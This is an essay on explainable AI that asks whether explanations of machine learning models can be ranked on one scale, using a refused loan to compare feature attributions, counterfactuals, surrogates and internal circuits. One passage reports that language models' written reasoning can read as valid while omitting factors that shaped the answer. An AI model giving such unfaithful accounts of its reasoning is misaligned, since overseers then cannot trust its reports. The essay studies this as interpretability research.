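# Pluralism about what makes explanations of machine learning models good, and whether they can be ranked on one scale

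## Explanations of machine learning models and what it means to rank them

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts its numerical parameters, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs match the example data well enough. Nobody can read that many parameters and tell why the model produced a particular output, so researchers have spent several decades building methods to explain such outputs. This field is called explainable AI or interpretability. An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained model, often with one input, and returns an explanation of its behaviour.

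Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list six families of methods for explaining machine learning models, from scores for each input to analyses of a network's internal computations. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. The respondents named 16 different techniques within the most popular family alone, and 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of the explanations they got. A ranking from best to worst would help these people. Whether such a ranking is possible depends on which qualities make an explanation good, and on whether those qualities together yield a single order.

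### One refused loan

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) explains one credit refusal in two ways. The lender's model estimates an above-average probability that the applicant will default.

Their first explanation is a feature attribution, which scores each input, or "feature", for its contribution to the output. They compute it with SHAP, a widely used method based on the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. The calculation starts from baseline values, such as the average income and the average loan. It then switches the features one at a time to the applicant's real values and records how much each switch changes the output. The effect of a switch can depend on the earlier switches, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders (SHAP samples them when there are too many). For this applicant, the loan amount's score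 is an increase of about 2.5% in the estimated probability of default.

The other explanation is a counterfactual, a set of features that changes the decision if all of them are changed, but not if only some are. This refusal has three counterfactuals. The lender would have granted credit if the loan amount had been average instead of high, if the income had been average instead of low, or if both figures that bound the applicant's credit score had been average.

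Counterfactuals cannot be read off the scores. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show this with two toy systems that each look at three yes/no features, all present. The first system decides "yes" if at least one of the first two features is present, the second only if both are. The Shapley values for the decision are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 in both systems, but reversing the decision requires removing both of those features in the first system and only one of them in the second. Scores for the model's numerical output can be even more misleading about the decision. If the output is *A*₁ + *A*₂ + 10*A*₁*A*₃ + 10*A*₂*A*₃ and the system decides "yes" at 1 or more, the third feature has the largest Shapley value (10, against 6 and 6), although removing it never changes the decision. SHAP is meant to explain predictions, not decisions, so this is not a flaw in the method.

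A counterfactual can also give the applicant a target. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) describes a loan applicant with an income of $30,000, whom the lending model would have approved if their income had been above $42,000 and everything else had stayed the same. The applicant does not learn from this how much the other features counted against them.

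A third option is a surrogate, a simple model that approximates the complicated one. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) classes surrogates as "function-based" explanations. A small decision tree or a short linear formula can approximate the lender's model for applicants similar to the refused one, and a set of if-then rules can approximate it for all applicants. For the refused applicant, the surrogate might be a rule such as "refuse if income is under $40,000 and the loan is over $15,000" (the figures are invented). Unlike a bare list of scores, a surrogate makes its own predictions, so anybody can count how often they match the model's.

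All three of these explanations describe how outputs depend on inputs. If the lender's model is a neural network and the investigator can look inside it, a fourth kind of explanation can describe its internal mechanism. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability. One form of such an explanation is a circuit, a subnetwork that does a particular task. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes the formal idea behind circuits. The investigator sorts the network's neurons into groups, matches each group to a variable in a small causal model that people can understand, and checks that interventions on the groups correspond to interventions on the variables. In a lending network, one group might compute the ratio of debt to income and another might compare that ratio with a limit.

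A sparse autoencoder works on the list of numbers, *h*, that one layer of the network produces. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites *h* as a set of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. (These features are internal patterns, not the inputs on the application form.) In the notation of *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), the reconstruction is

*ĥ* = *b* + Σ *z*ᶠ *d*ᶠ,

where *z*ᶠ is how strongly feature *f* is active, *d*ᶠ is the direction that belongs to the feature, and *b* is a constant. Training balances two aims, a reconstruction close to *h* and few active features. The features come without names. As *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) describes for financial language models, another AI model looks at the texts that activate a feature most and proposes a label, for instance "references to London".

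An account of a model's internals can include information that no description of its inputs and outputs would. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary draft, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave language models pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or of White Americans. The decisions showed no bias, but the models' internal states differed between the two groups, and the researchers could reverse decisions by injecting that difference into particular layers. A counterfactual explanation for one of these applicants would correctly omit the name, since changing it would not change the decision. Sparse autoencoders did not let the researchers trace the difference to specific features. Language models are not the standard tool for credit scoring, so the case illustrates what an internal account might add but is not evidence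 about ordinary lenders.

So the applicant could be given at least four explanations, which answer different questions. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) distinguishes several questions that one person could ask after a refusal, including why the decision was made, which nearby inputs would have reversed it, and which model made it. The answer to the last question could lead the applicant to object to the model itself instead of changing their finances. Other people will have different questions about the same model. In a demonstration in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya et al., 2019), the loan officer sees earlier customers with similar profiles and how they repaid.

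### Faithfulness, plausibility and what researchers reward

Faithfulness (also called "fidelity") is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) set out this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* and pointed out that an explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the lender trains a second program on reasons that human loan officers once wrote, and uses it to produce a paragraph for each refusal. The paragraphs will seem plausible because they resemble what loan officers write, but nothing in the procedure ensures that they reflect the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in a setting with legal consequences, such as a judge reading a prediction of reoffending.

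Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that this text can read like a valid derivation and still omit factors that affected the answer. The usual measurements of plausibility don't help to catch these omissions. Researchers compare the words an explanation highlights with those human annotators marked, or they ask people directly, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. A high score shows that the explanation agrees with people's judgments, but the model may have done something else.

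Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, use "faithfulness" narrowly to mean accuracy about the model's behaviour for a particular input. Jacovi and Goldberg use it more widely to mean accuracy about the model's reasoning process. In the mortgage experiment, an explanation could be faithful in the first sense but not the second, because it could be right about every decision without describing the internal difference.

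To ask properly whether plausibility should count in an explanation's favour at all, we need another distinction, between explanatory virtues and explanatory values. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a virtue as a property that reliably indicates truth, so that people ought to prefer explanations that have it, and a value as a property that scientists in fact prize. Their definition of a virtue is rather strict, since it would count usefulness to the applicant only so far as useful explanations tend to be true. A wider definition counts any property that gives a reason to prefer one explanation to another. The wider definition is better here because whether usefulness should count is part of the dispute.

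Observation can show what people value. Of the practitioners whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 53% had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and 29% because rigorous research supported it (they could give more than one reason). Popularity is clearly a value but not a virtue, because it gives no reason to think one explanation of the refusal better than another. Plausibility is harder to classify. People reward it, and an explanation that convinces nobody is of little use, but plausibility is a reason to prefer an explanation only if the explanation is also faithful.

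### Three claims that pass as pluralism

Writers on explanation often call themselves pluralists, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Some people use "pluralism" to mean that there are several kinds of explanation. Räz defines the term this way, and so does Yao (2021) in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*. Yao distinguishes explanations that expose a model's inner mechanism, that make an output understandable, that support stable generalisations about the model, and that justify its use in a social setting. Each kind has its own criteria of success, and none replaces the others. On this view, the circuit and the counterfactual may not be competitors. But someone could hold this view and still believe that explanations of the same kind can be strictly ordered, so that there is always a best counterfactual, for example.

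Others mean that there are several explanatory virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their framework pluralist because it draws virtues from four philosophical accounts of explanation. These virtues include simplicity, unification (how far one explanation ties together many different pieces of behaviour) and fit (how probable the explanation makes the behaviour already observed). This view is also compatible with a single ranking, provided there is a correct formula for trading the virtues off. For example, one of their definitions subtracts an explanation's complexity from the logarithm of its fit, and someone could accept that there are many virtues and still rank explanations by that difference alone.

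The remaining claim is that no weighting of the virtues is privileged. An example from Subhash and colleagues makes this claim attractive. A loan applicant needs a short list of features with no false entries, because they will act on it and may have little time for a long one. A scientist studying a model of protein interactions can discard false entries, and would rather read a long list than miss something. Each can defend their priorities, and it is hard to see what would make one set correct for both. One could answer that every purpose has its own correct weighting. Explanations could then be ranked for each purpose, but no single ranking would hold for all purposes.

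The claim about weightings bears most directly on whether explanations have a single ranking, because someone can accept that there are several kinds of explanation and several virtues and still hold that there is a single ranking. From here on, "pluralism" on its own means the view that several virtues count in their own right and that no single weighting of them is privileged. "Monism" means the view that one virtue, or one formula, determines how explanations rank.

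### Complete rankings and dominance

In a complete ranking, any two explanations can be compared (ties are allowed), and the comparisons are transitive. If the counterfactual ranks above the attribution and the attribution ranks above the surrogate, the counterfactual must rank above the surrogate.

Pluralists need not think that explanations can never be compared. One explanation dominates another when it is at least as good on every virtue and better on at least one, and in that case the weighting makes no difference as long as every virtue has some weight. Take invented scores out of ten for the refused applicant:

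| Explanation | Faithfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 8 | 5 |
| Surrogate | 6 | 4 |
| Counterfactual | 6 | 9 |

The surrogate loses to both of the others by dominance. Between the attribution and the counterfactual, dominance gives no answer. With equal weights the counterfactual wins, 7.5 to 6.5. If faithfulness has three quarters of the weight, the attribution wins, 7.25 to 6.75, and the order turns over at a weight of exactly two thirds. A monist has to defend some position on that scale, including either end of it. A pluralist says that the order of these two is open until somebody supplies a purpose, and perhaps even then. (The arithmetic also assumes that a point of faithfulness and a point of simplicity are comparable amounts, which is a large assumption.)

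Most published comparisons rank explanation methods rather than individual explanations. *DeepFaith* (2025), which introduces a method of the same name, scores each method on ten tests of faithfulness, averages each score over all the test inputs, ranks the methods on every test, and then averages the ranks. On one image task, DeepFaith has a mean rank of 3.4, ahead of Kernel SHAP at 4.2. Neither method does better on every test. DeepFaith beats Kernel SHAP by 0.217 to 0.018 on one test but loses by 0.475 to 0.649 on another.

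Averages of this sort are useful to a lender that must choose one method for all its customers. They are less useful to a person whose loan it refused, because a method that does better on average can still give the worse explanation in their case. A method could also have the best average while its explanations are systematically less accurate for one group of applicants. Subhash and colleagues list homogeneity among the properties of explanations, meaning that a quality such as faithfulness is the same across subgroups.

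Ranking explanations takes the same steps as ranking methods. Somebody has to choose which virtues count and measure each one. Measuring a virtue requires an operationalisation, a formula or test that turns a virtue stated in words into something measurable. They also have to decide what to do when the virtues conflict, and combine the results into one order with an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns several scores or rankings into one. A monist who recognises a single virtue has no conflicts between virtues to resolve, but still has to measure that virtue, and the choice of test can change the ranking. For example, Shanklin and colleagues prove that published tests of faithfulness can put the same two explanations in opposite orders.

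## The virtues an explanation can have

Philosophers of science have compiled lists of virtues for comparing scientific theories, as machine learning researchers have for comparing explanation methods. The lists overlap less than one might expect, mostly because the two groups evaluate different things.

### Kuhn's values and the dimensions of explanatory power

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), named five criteria for choosing between scientific theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Accuracy here means a theory's fit with observations, not how often a model's predictions are right. A consistent theory contradicts neither itself nor other accepted theories. Scope is how far a theory applies beyond the observations that prompted it. A fruitful theory leads scientists to new phenomena or to overlooked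 relationships among known ones. Kuhn considered fruitfulness less standard than the other criteria but especially important in practice. He thought scientists share these criteria, but that the criteria don't provide an algorithm for choosing theories.

Ylikoski and Kuorikoski's *Dissecting explanatory power* (2010) lists five dimensions on which an explanation can be good: non-sensitivity, precision, factual accuracy, degree of integration and cognitive salience. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (2020) restates four of them for machine learning. A non-sensitive explanation does not depend on unimportant details. An explanation is less factually accurate when it gives less detail, for example by rounding an applicant's income to the nearest $10,000. Integration is how generally the explanation applies, and cognitive salience is how easily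 a person can grasp it. The 2020 paper leaves out precision, which is how narrowly an explanation specifies what it explains. For instance, explaining why the model refused the applicant $20,000 when it would have granted $15,000 is more precise than explaining only why it refused.

Ylikoski and Kuorikoski also try to explain why these dimensions are virtues. They treat understanding as an ability to make inferences, especially about what would have happened if something had been different. On this view, a good explanation of the refusal lets the applicant work out what the model would do with a smaller loan or a higher income.

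Faithfulness is not among the five. According to Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, this is because philosophers assume that the explanations they compare are true, and would see no point in discussing a false one. Nobody can assume this in machine learning, where many explanations only approximate the model.

### Fit, descriptiveness and co-explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn most of the philosophers' virtues into formulas. They draw on the Bayesian account of explanation, Kuhn's, the physicist David Deutsch's, and the "nomological" account, on which explanations appeal to general laws. Their framework is for mechanistic interpretability, and they consider an explanation's virtues only if it is about the network itself, refers to things that really exist inside it, describes a causal chain step by step, and makes predictions that could turn out false. The attribution and the counterfactual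 for the refused applicant would not qualify, because neither describes the model's internal steps. Most of the formulas, though, can be applied to anything that assigns probabilities to what a model does.

The Bayesian virtues come from Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*. Suppose *E* is an explanation and *x* is a set of observations *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ. The fit of *E* is P(*x* | *E*), the probability of the observations if *E* is true. Its logarithm splits into two parts:

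log P(*x* | *E*) = Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | *E*) + log [P(*x* | *E*) / Π P(*x*ᵢ | *E*)]

An explanation's descriptiveness sums how well it predicts each observation in isolation. Its co-explanation measures how much better it predicts the observations jointly than one at a time.

For example, suppose an investigator starts from an application that the lender's model approves. Raising the loan amount turns the approval into a refusal, and lowering the income does so too. One explanation is a shared cause: the model computes the ratio of debt to income and uses it in both cases. According to this explanation, there is a probability of one half that both changes cause a refusal and one half that neither does. A rival explanation is that the model handles the loan amount and the income separately, and that each change causes a refusal with probability 0.7, independently of the other. (The probabilities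 are invented.) In bits, that is, with logarithms to base 2, the results are:

| | Shared cause | Separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Logarithm of fit | −1.00 | −1.03 |
| Descriptiveness | −2.00 | −1.03 |
| Co-explanation | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the refusals share a cause, each has a probability of 0.5, and the probability of both is also 0.5. This is twice the 0.25 that comes from multiplying the individual probabilities, so the co-explanation is one bit. If the causes are separate, each refusal has a probability of 0.7 and the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.7, so there is no co-explanation.

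The two explanations have almost the same fit for very different reasons. The shared cause scores higher on co-explanation, and the other explanation scores higher on descriptiveness. The shared cause comes out ahead overall only if a bit of co-explanation counts for at least 97% as much as a bit of descriptiveness. Bayesian reasoning weights them equally, since they add up to the logarithm of fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list of virtues includes both fit and co-explanation, so anyone who scores explanations on both counts co-explanation twice.

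Wojtowicz and DeDeo think that giving unequal weights to the virtues produces characteristic errors. A conspiracy theorist, for example, achieves high co-explanation by linking many odd facts to one hidden cause, but gives too little weight to how elaborate that cause has to be.

The split between descriptiveness and co-explanation also depends on how the investigator records the data. Wojtowicz and DeDeo give a medical example, in which doctors stop recording a patient's temperature and instead record temperature minus blood oxygenation. In the loan case, suppose the investigator records whether raising the loan amount caused a refusal, and then whether lowering the income had the *same* result. These records contain the same information as before. But the co-explanation of the shared cause drops from 1 bit to 0, because a matching result is now certain, so the first result no longer makes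 the second more likely. The co-explanation of the separate causes rises from 0 to 0.27 bits (a refusal has probability 0.7 and a match 0.58, which multiply to 0.41, while the probability of both is 0.49). The two explanations therefore swap places on co-explanation, although their fit has not changed. Anyone who wants to rank explanations by co-explanation needs a reason to prefer one way of recording the data.

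### Precision, power and unification

Fit, descriptiveness and co-explanation depend on what the investigator has observed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi class precision as a theoretical virtue, meaning that an explanation has it or lacks it before any data come in. A precise explanation concentrates its predictions on few outcomes. "Objects fall at 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "objects fall". Precision divides in the same way as the logarithm of fit:

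Precision(*E*) = 𝔼[log P(*x* | *E*)]

Power(*E*) = 𝔼[Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | *E*)]

Unification(*E*) = Precision(*E*) − Power(*E*)

Power is therefore expected descriptiveness, and unification is expected co-explanation. The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over possible observations, weighted by their probabilities, and the choice of probabilities matters a great deal.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's text and formula for precision seem to differ on which probabilities to use as weights. Their text defines precision as the expected log-probability of the data "conditional on the explanation being true", so the weights should be the explanation's own probabilities. Their formula doesn't mention the explanation when it takes the average. It uses data sampled from 𝒳, which they define as the set of possible observations. A set doesn't specify probabilities, so the most natural reading is that each observation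 is weighted by how often it actually occurs. Wojtowicz and DeDeo, whose definition they use, explicitly take the expectation under the explanation, and note that precision is then the negative of the explanation's entropy (a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is). This agrees with Ayonrinde and Jaburi's text, so their formula presumably contains a notational slip.

The formula as printed measures how well an explanation will fit further data, whereas the definition in words measures how narrow its predictions are, right or wrong. This difference can reverse a ranking. Under the definition in words, which uses each explanation's own probabilities, the shared cause is more precise, at −1 bit against −1.76 for the separate causes. Its unification is also higher, at 1 bit against 0. But if the causes are in fact separate, exactly one of the two changes will cause a refusal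 in 42% of cases. The shared-cause explanation gives those cases a probability of zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The printed formula averages over what the model really does, so it gives the shared cause a precision of minus infinity and ranks it below the separate causes.

Narrow predictions are not obviously good. Wojtowicz and DeDeo say that power can be a virtue or a vice. Powerful explanations are easier to refute and easier to learn from experience, but when the world is unpredictable, a less powerful explanation may leave more possibilities open. Statisticians who follow the principle of maximum entropy even minimise precision, to presume as little as possible. People do not always prefer unifying explanations either. In an experiment Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe, participants considered why Lois had painted her nails in the shower. Obsessive-compulsive disorder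 would also explain many other behaviours, but participants tended to prefer the explanation that she was afraid of spilling polish on an antique rug.

### Fruitfulness, simplicity and being hard to vary

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define fruitfulness as P(*x*_new | *E*), the probability of new data *x*_new given an explanation *E* that was made before anyone had the data. This is the same idea as testing a model on examples it wasn't trained on. One of their examples is general relativity, which Einstein published before astronomers observed the sun bending starlight. The formula covers only part of what Kuhn meant, because a theory could assign a high probability to new observations without giving anyone a reason to look for them, and Einstein's theory did give astronomers a reason to look for the bending. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also count practical usefulness as a kind of fruitfulness, for example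 if a sparse autoencoder's features help researchers remove knowledge from a model.

They consider three measures of simplicity, and lower is better on each. Parsimony counts the entities that an explanation posits. Conciseness is the length of its description in bits, given some background theory. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. Suppose a surrogate for the lender's model lists 1,000 loan limits, one for each income band, and each limit is $250 higher than the previous one. This surrogate posits many entities and takes a long time to write out, but a program of a few lines can generate it. Parsimony is rather crude, since an enormous lookup table and a single number can both count as one entity. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every explanation, so in practice people have to approximate it.

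The choice between these measures has affected sparse autoencoders. Standard training favors few active features, which is a form of parsimony. A larger dictionary of narrower features can reduce the number that are active, but picking a feature out of a larger dictionary takes more information, which parsimony ignores. Ayonrinde and two co-authors tried description length instead. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say this prevented unwanted splitting of features, gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and made the resulting explanation unique.

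Deutsch's contribution is the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily modify it to accommodate contrary evidence. His example is the seasons. In the Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is with Hades. The myth is falsifiable (it implies that winter comes everywhere at once), but a storyteller could replace any of the characters and keep the same predictions. The tilt of the Earth's axis leaves no such freedom. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

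*hv*(*E*) = log P(*x* | *E*) − *k*(*E*),

where *k* is a measure of complexity. In other words, no small edit to the explanation increases its log-fit by more than it increases its complexity.

This definition has three problems. First, replacing Demeter with another goddess changes neither the fit nor the complexity, so the myth fails only if every edit has to make the explanation strictly worse. Under that requirement the axis-tilt explanation fails too, because replacing a word with a synonym doesn't make it worse, so the definition works only in a language without synonyms. Second, the formula uses fit to data already observed, while its motivation is that edits should reduce success on *new* data. Third, an explanation either is or isn't at a local maximum, so the definition can't rank explanations that are all hard to vary unless one also compares their *hv* values.

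That further step would bring the account close to the Bayesian one. If every extra bit of complexity halves an explanation's prior probability (its probability before anyone has seen the data), then *hv*(*E*) is the logarithm of the explanation's probability given the data, up to a constant. On this assumption, an explanation is hard to vary when no small edit would make it more probable, so it's unclear whether being hard to vary is a separate virtue.

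Ayonrinde and Jaburi also adapt a test for ad hoc additions from the philosopher Samuel Schindler. An addition is ad hoc if it accounts for awkward data but neither the original explanation nor background knowledge supports it. An example would be a special clause in a surrogate that covers only one applicant.

An explanation has the nomological virtue, for which there is no formula, if it appeals to general laws. A law has to be true by more than coincidence, so "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, but "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" is not. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that research on neural networks has few such laws so far.

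They do not assign weights to their virtues, but they consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important. They illustrate this with an explanation that lists every calculation a network performs on an input. This trace is consistent, falsifiable and as accurate as possible about that input, but it is useless as an explanation because it compresses nothing.

### The properties that machine learning researchers measure

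*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviews how more than 300 papers evaluated explanation methods and groups the criteria under twelve properties. The right-hand column of the table below gives the nearest virtue on the philosophers' lists, though in several rows the match is a matter of judgment.

| Property | Meaning | Nearest philosophical virtue |
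|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is faithful to the model | None (philosophers tend to assume truth) |
| Completeness | It covers much of the model's behaviour | Scope |
| Consistency | Identical inputs have identical explanations | None |
| Continuity | Similar inputs have similar explanations | Non-sensitivity, loosely |
| Contrastivity | It answers "why not?" and "what if?" questions | Precision, in the contrastive sense |
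| Covariate complexity | People can understand its terms and how they interact | Cognitive salience |
| Compactness | It is short | Simplicity |
| Composition | Its format and organisation are clear | Cognitive salience |
| Confidence | It includes accurate information about probabilities | None |
| Context | It is relevant to the user's needs | None |
| Coherence | It agrees with prior knowledge and beliefs | Consistency with accepted theories |
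| Controllability | The user can influence it | None |

Some of the names are misleading. Consistency here does not mean freedom from contradiction, and coherence is what other researchers call plausibility. Nauta and colleagues separate coherence from correctness because an accurate explanation of a faulty model can look wrong.

Researchers still use the list, but not always with its original meanings. *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on time series classification, measures coherence by how much different explanation methods agree with each other. This is different from consistency with the user's beliefs, since several methods could agree on an explanation that contradicts those beliefs.

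Subhash and colleagues surveyed only properties that someone had defined with a formula, and sorted nearly all of them into four groups: robustness, faithfulness, compactness and homogeneity. They define compactness as the mental effort that an explanation demands, but the formulas they found all measure some form of size. Robustness applies only to explanations of particular inputs, because an explanation of the whole model doesn't change with the input. They suggest that homogeneity is a kind of robustness to changes in the subgroup a person belongs to.

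They say that their approach reduces the twelve properties to four, but it does so partly by leaving some out. Controllability and relevance to the user's needs, for example, don't seem to fit into any of the four groups. The four also include homogeneity, which is not among the twelve because Nauta and colleagues treated fairness as outside the scope of their review.

Neither list includes the philosophers' virtues of unification, co-explanation, being hard to vary, or appeal to general laws. Fruitfulness is nearly missing too, although Nauta and colleagues mention under continuity that an explanation should generalise beyond one input. One likely reason is that most of the methods they reviewed explain single predictions, and an explanation of a single prediction, such as one refused loan, has nothing to unify.

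Unification can be added back to an explanation. *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues* (Zukerman, 2024) gives the example of a model that judges a car acceptable because it has four doors and a large boot. A more unifying explanation adds that the model accepts 70 of the 80 cars with those features. For explanations that consist of examples, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose measuring how different the examples are from one another. In their test on a model that recognises rotated handwritten digits, the methods scored from 8.81 to 11.01 on this measure. The highest-scoring method's examples were less representative of the model's predictions than the lowest-scoring method's, with an average error of 0.70 compared with 0.04.

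The properties with no counterpart in philosophy mostly concern sets of explanations. Robustness, homogeneity and consistency (in the sense of the table) all depend on how the explanations that a method gives for different inputs, or on different runs, compare with each other, so a single explanation can't have them. Philosophers usually compare a few theories that scientists worked out by hand, and have had little reason to ask what happens when one procedure produces an explanation for each of ten thousand loan applicants. Even continuity and non-sensitivity, which seem to match, do so only loosely, because non-sensitivity is whether one explanation still holds when details change, while continuity is whether the method returns a similar explanation for a slightly different applicant.

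Researchers also disagree about which philosophical virtues apply to explanations of machine learning models. Zukerman thinks that refutability is not relevant to an explanation of a single output, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations to be falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi seem to be right, at least for counterfactuals. If an explanation implies that the model would have approved a loan at an income of $43,000, anyone with access to the model can enter that income and check.

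### Truth, understanding and use

Virtues in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's strict sense indicate truth, but not all philosophers agree that everything on their list does. Zukerman describes Bas van Fraassen's division between epistemic virtues, such as consistency and agreement with the data, which help people understand the world, and pragmatic virtues, which give reasons to prefer a theory whether or not it is true. Van Fraassen counts simplicity and unification as pragmatic. Saatsi (2022), in *Explanatory Power*, similarly separates how explanations relate to reality from how they relate to the people who use them to understand it. For machine learning, it helps to divide the pragmatic virtues further, because what helps a person understand a model does not always help them act.

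Fit is evidence that an explanation is true, and so is co-explanation, to the extent that it contributes to fit. Fruitfulness is better evidence, because nobody can tailor an explanation to data they don't have. Consistency is necessary for truth but a weak sign of it, since most false explanations are consistent too. Faithfulness is truth about the model, which the other virtues are supposed to indicate.

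Falsifiability and being hard to vary matter because they affect how strongly the other evidence supports an explanation. A surrogate model with a special clause for every applicant it would otherwise get wrong would fit past decisions perfectly, but we would learn almost nothing from that fit about the next decision.

The case for precision as a sign of truth is weaker. "The model refused because the debt ratio was above 0.43" cannot be more probable than "the model refused because the debt ratio was above some limit". A precise explanation becomes more credible only when its predictions turn out to be right, and we already count that when we assess its fit. The same is true of power. One could still prefer precise explanations because they are more informative, but that is not a reason to think they are true.

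Simplicity is the most disputed case. Wojtowicz and DeDeo treat it as part of an explanation's prior probability, so it can count towards truth, but they also list benefits unrelated to truth, such as being easier to remember, teach and apply without mistakes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that because neural networks develop structures that compress information as they learn to generalise, a good explanation of them should be compressed as well. This gives some support to simple explanations of what a network does in general, but much less to simple explanations of its odd mistakes, which need not follow from any short rule.

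An explanation's agreement with prior knowledge is evidence that it is true only if that knowledge is relevant to how the model behaves. A loan officer may find an explanation implausible because no sensible lender would refuse credit on those grounds, but a model trained on flawed data might. Knowledge of how such models usually behave is better evidence than knowledge of lending, and the prior probability of an explanation should depend on it.

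Cognitive salience, understandable terms and a clear format help people understand an explanation, but they are not evidence that it is true. Contrastivity also helps, if Ylikoski and Kuorikoski are right that understanding is the ability to work out what would have happened if things had been different. Information about probabilities may or may not help. Nauta and colleagues report that some researchers doubt its value because people are bad at estimating probabilities.

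Relevance to the user's needs, controllability, homogeneity and robustness mainly make an explanation useful. Robustness helps because, as Subhash and colleagues explain, users often assume that an explanation for one input also applies to similar ones, and they can make bad decisions if it doesn't. But robustness is not in general a sign that an explanation is true, since a faithful explanation may have to change abruptly where the model's behaviour does.

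These differences affect how a virtue's place on the list can be defended. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, objects that Kuhn's values have no epistemic grounding, and argues that objectivity requires norms that reliably lead to the truth. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* contains a related objection, that the word "values" suggests scientists choose their criteria freely. Both objections are serious for fit and simplicity if scientists offer these virtues as signs of truth. They don't apply to controllability, because the refused applicant can want it without any theory of how it relates to truth.

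## The case for pluralism and the case for one measure

If every virtue mattered only as a sign of truth, or only because it made explanations useful, the virtues would have correct weights, and researchers might eventually find them. Pluralists think there are no correct weights. They argue from the fact that many kinds of people ask many kinds of questions about a model. Monists think all these people ultimately want the same thing, but disagree about whether it is truth, usefulness or probability.

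### Different questions

Yao argues for pluralism from the requests that people make:

1. People who ask for an explanation of a model want different things.
2. What makes an explanation good depends on what the person wants.
3. Therefore, no single standard applies to all explanations.

The support for the first premise is a classification of requests. A request can concern the model's mechanism or the people and institutions around it, and it can concern one case or a general pattern. This gives four types:

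| Type | Concerns | In the loan case | Example methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Mechanism, one case | Which features led the model to refuse this application? | Saliency maps, LIME, Shapley values |
| Explication | People, one case | Does the applicant understand the refusal? | Interface design, "what if" tools |
| Expectation | Mechanism, general | How does the model tend to treat applications like this? | Interpretable models, robustness guarantees |
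| Role | People, general | Should a lender use this model for such decisions? | Human review, regulation |

A saliency map is a heat map of how much each part of an image influenced a model's output. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one input.

The types of explanation have different standards. A diagnostic explanation has to name the real causes of the output. An explication has to make somebody understand, and Yao points out that it can do this without being fully accurate. For example, teachers start with Newtonian physics, which is only approximately right, because students understand it more easily. An expectation explanation has to hold across many applications. A role explanation has to show that the model meets what society expects of whoever makes such decisions. Yao compares this with learning that a doctor wrote a wrong prescription. We then know that the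 writer had the authority to prescribe, but not whether they misjudged the patient or relied on a faulty test.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it still allows a strict ranking within each type, which is usually the ranking people want. Saliency maps, LIME and Shapley values are all diagnostic, so the classification doesn't help a developer choose between LIME and SHAP. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) cites research in which the explanations from these two methods rarely agreed.

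The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) describes the philosopher Sandra Mitchell's distinction between two kinds of pluralism. Under "compatible" pluralism, several explanations of one phenomenon coexist permanently because the phenomenon has many levels and components. Under "competitive" pluralism, they coexist only until scientists find out which one is right. A diagnostic explanation and a role explanation are compatible. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two teams proposed contradictory mechanisms for how a model performs the same algorithmic task. Those explanations can't both be right, whatever questions they were meant to answer.

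Yao's account also gives monists an argument, because all four types of explanation rest on one theory of causes. On this theory, X causes Y if changing X would change Y or its probability, and an explanation succeeds if it identifies something people can change to get the effect they want. A monist could therefore propose ranking every explanation by how effective the corresponding intervention is. But the effects have no common unit. One intervention reverses a refusal, another helps the applicant understand it, and another leads a regulator to restrict the model. All these explanations can be judged by whether they achieve their intended effects, but that shared standard doesn't provide a way to rank explanations with different kinds of effects against each other.

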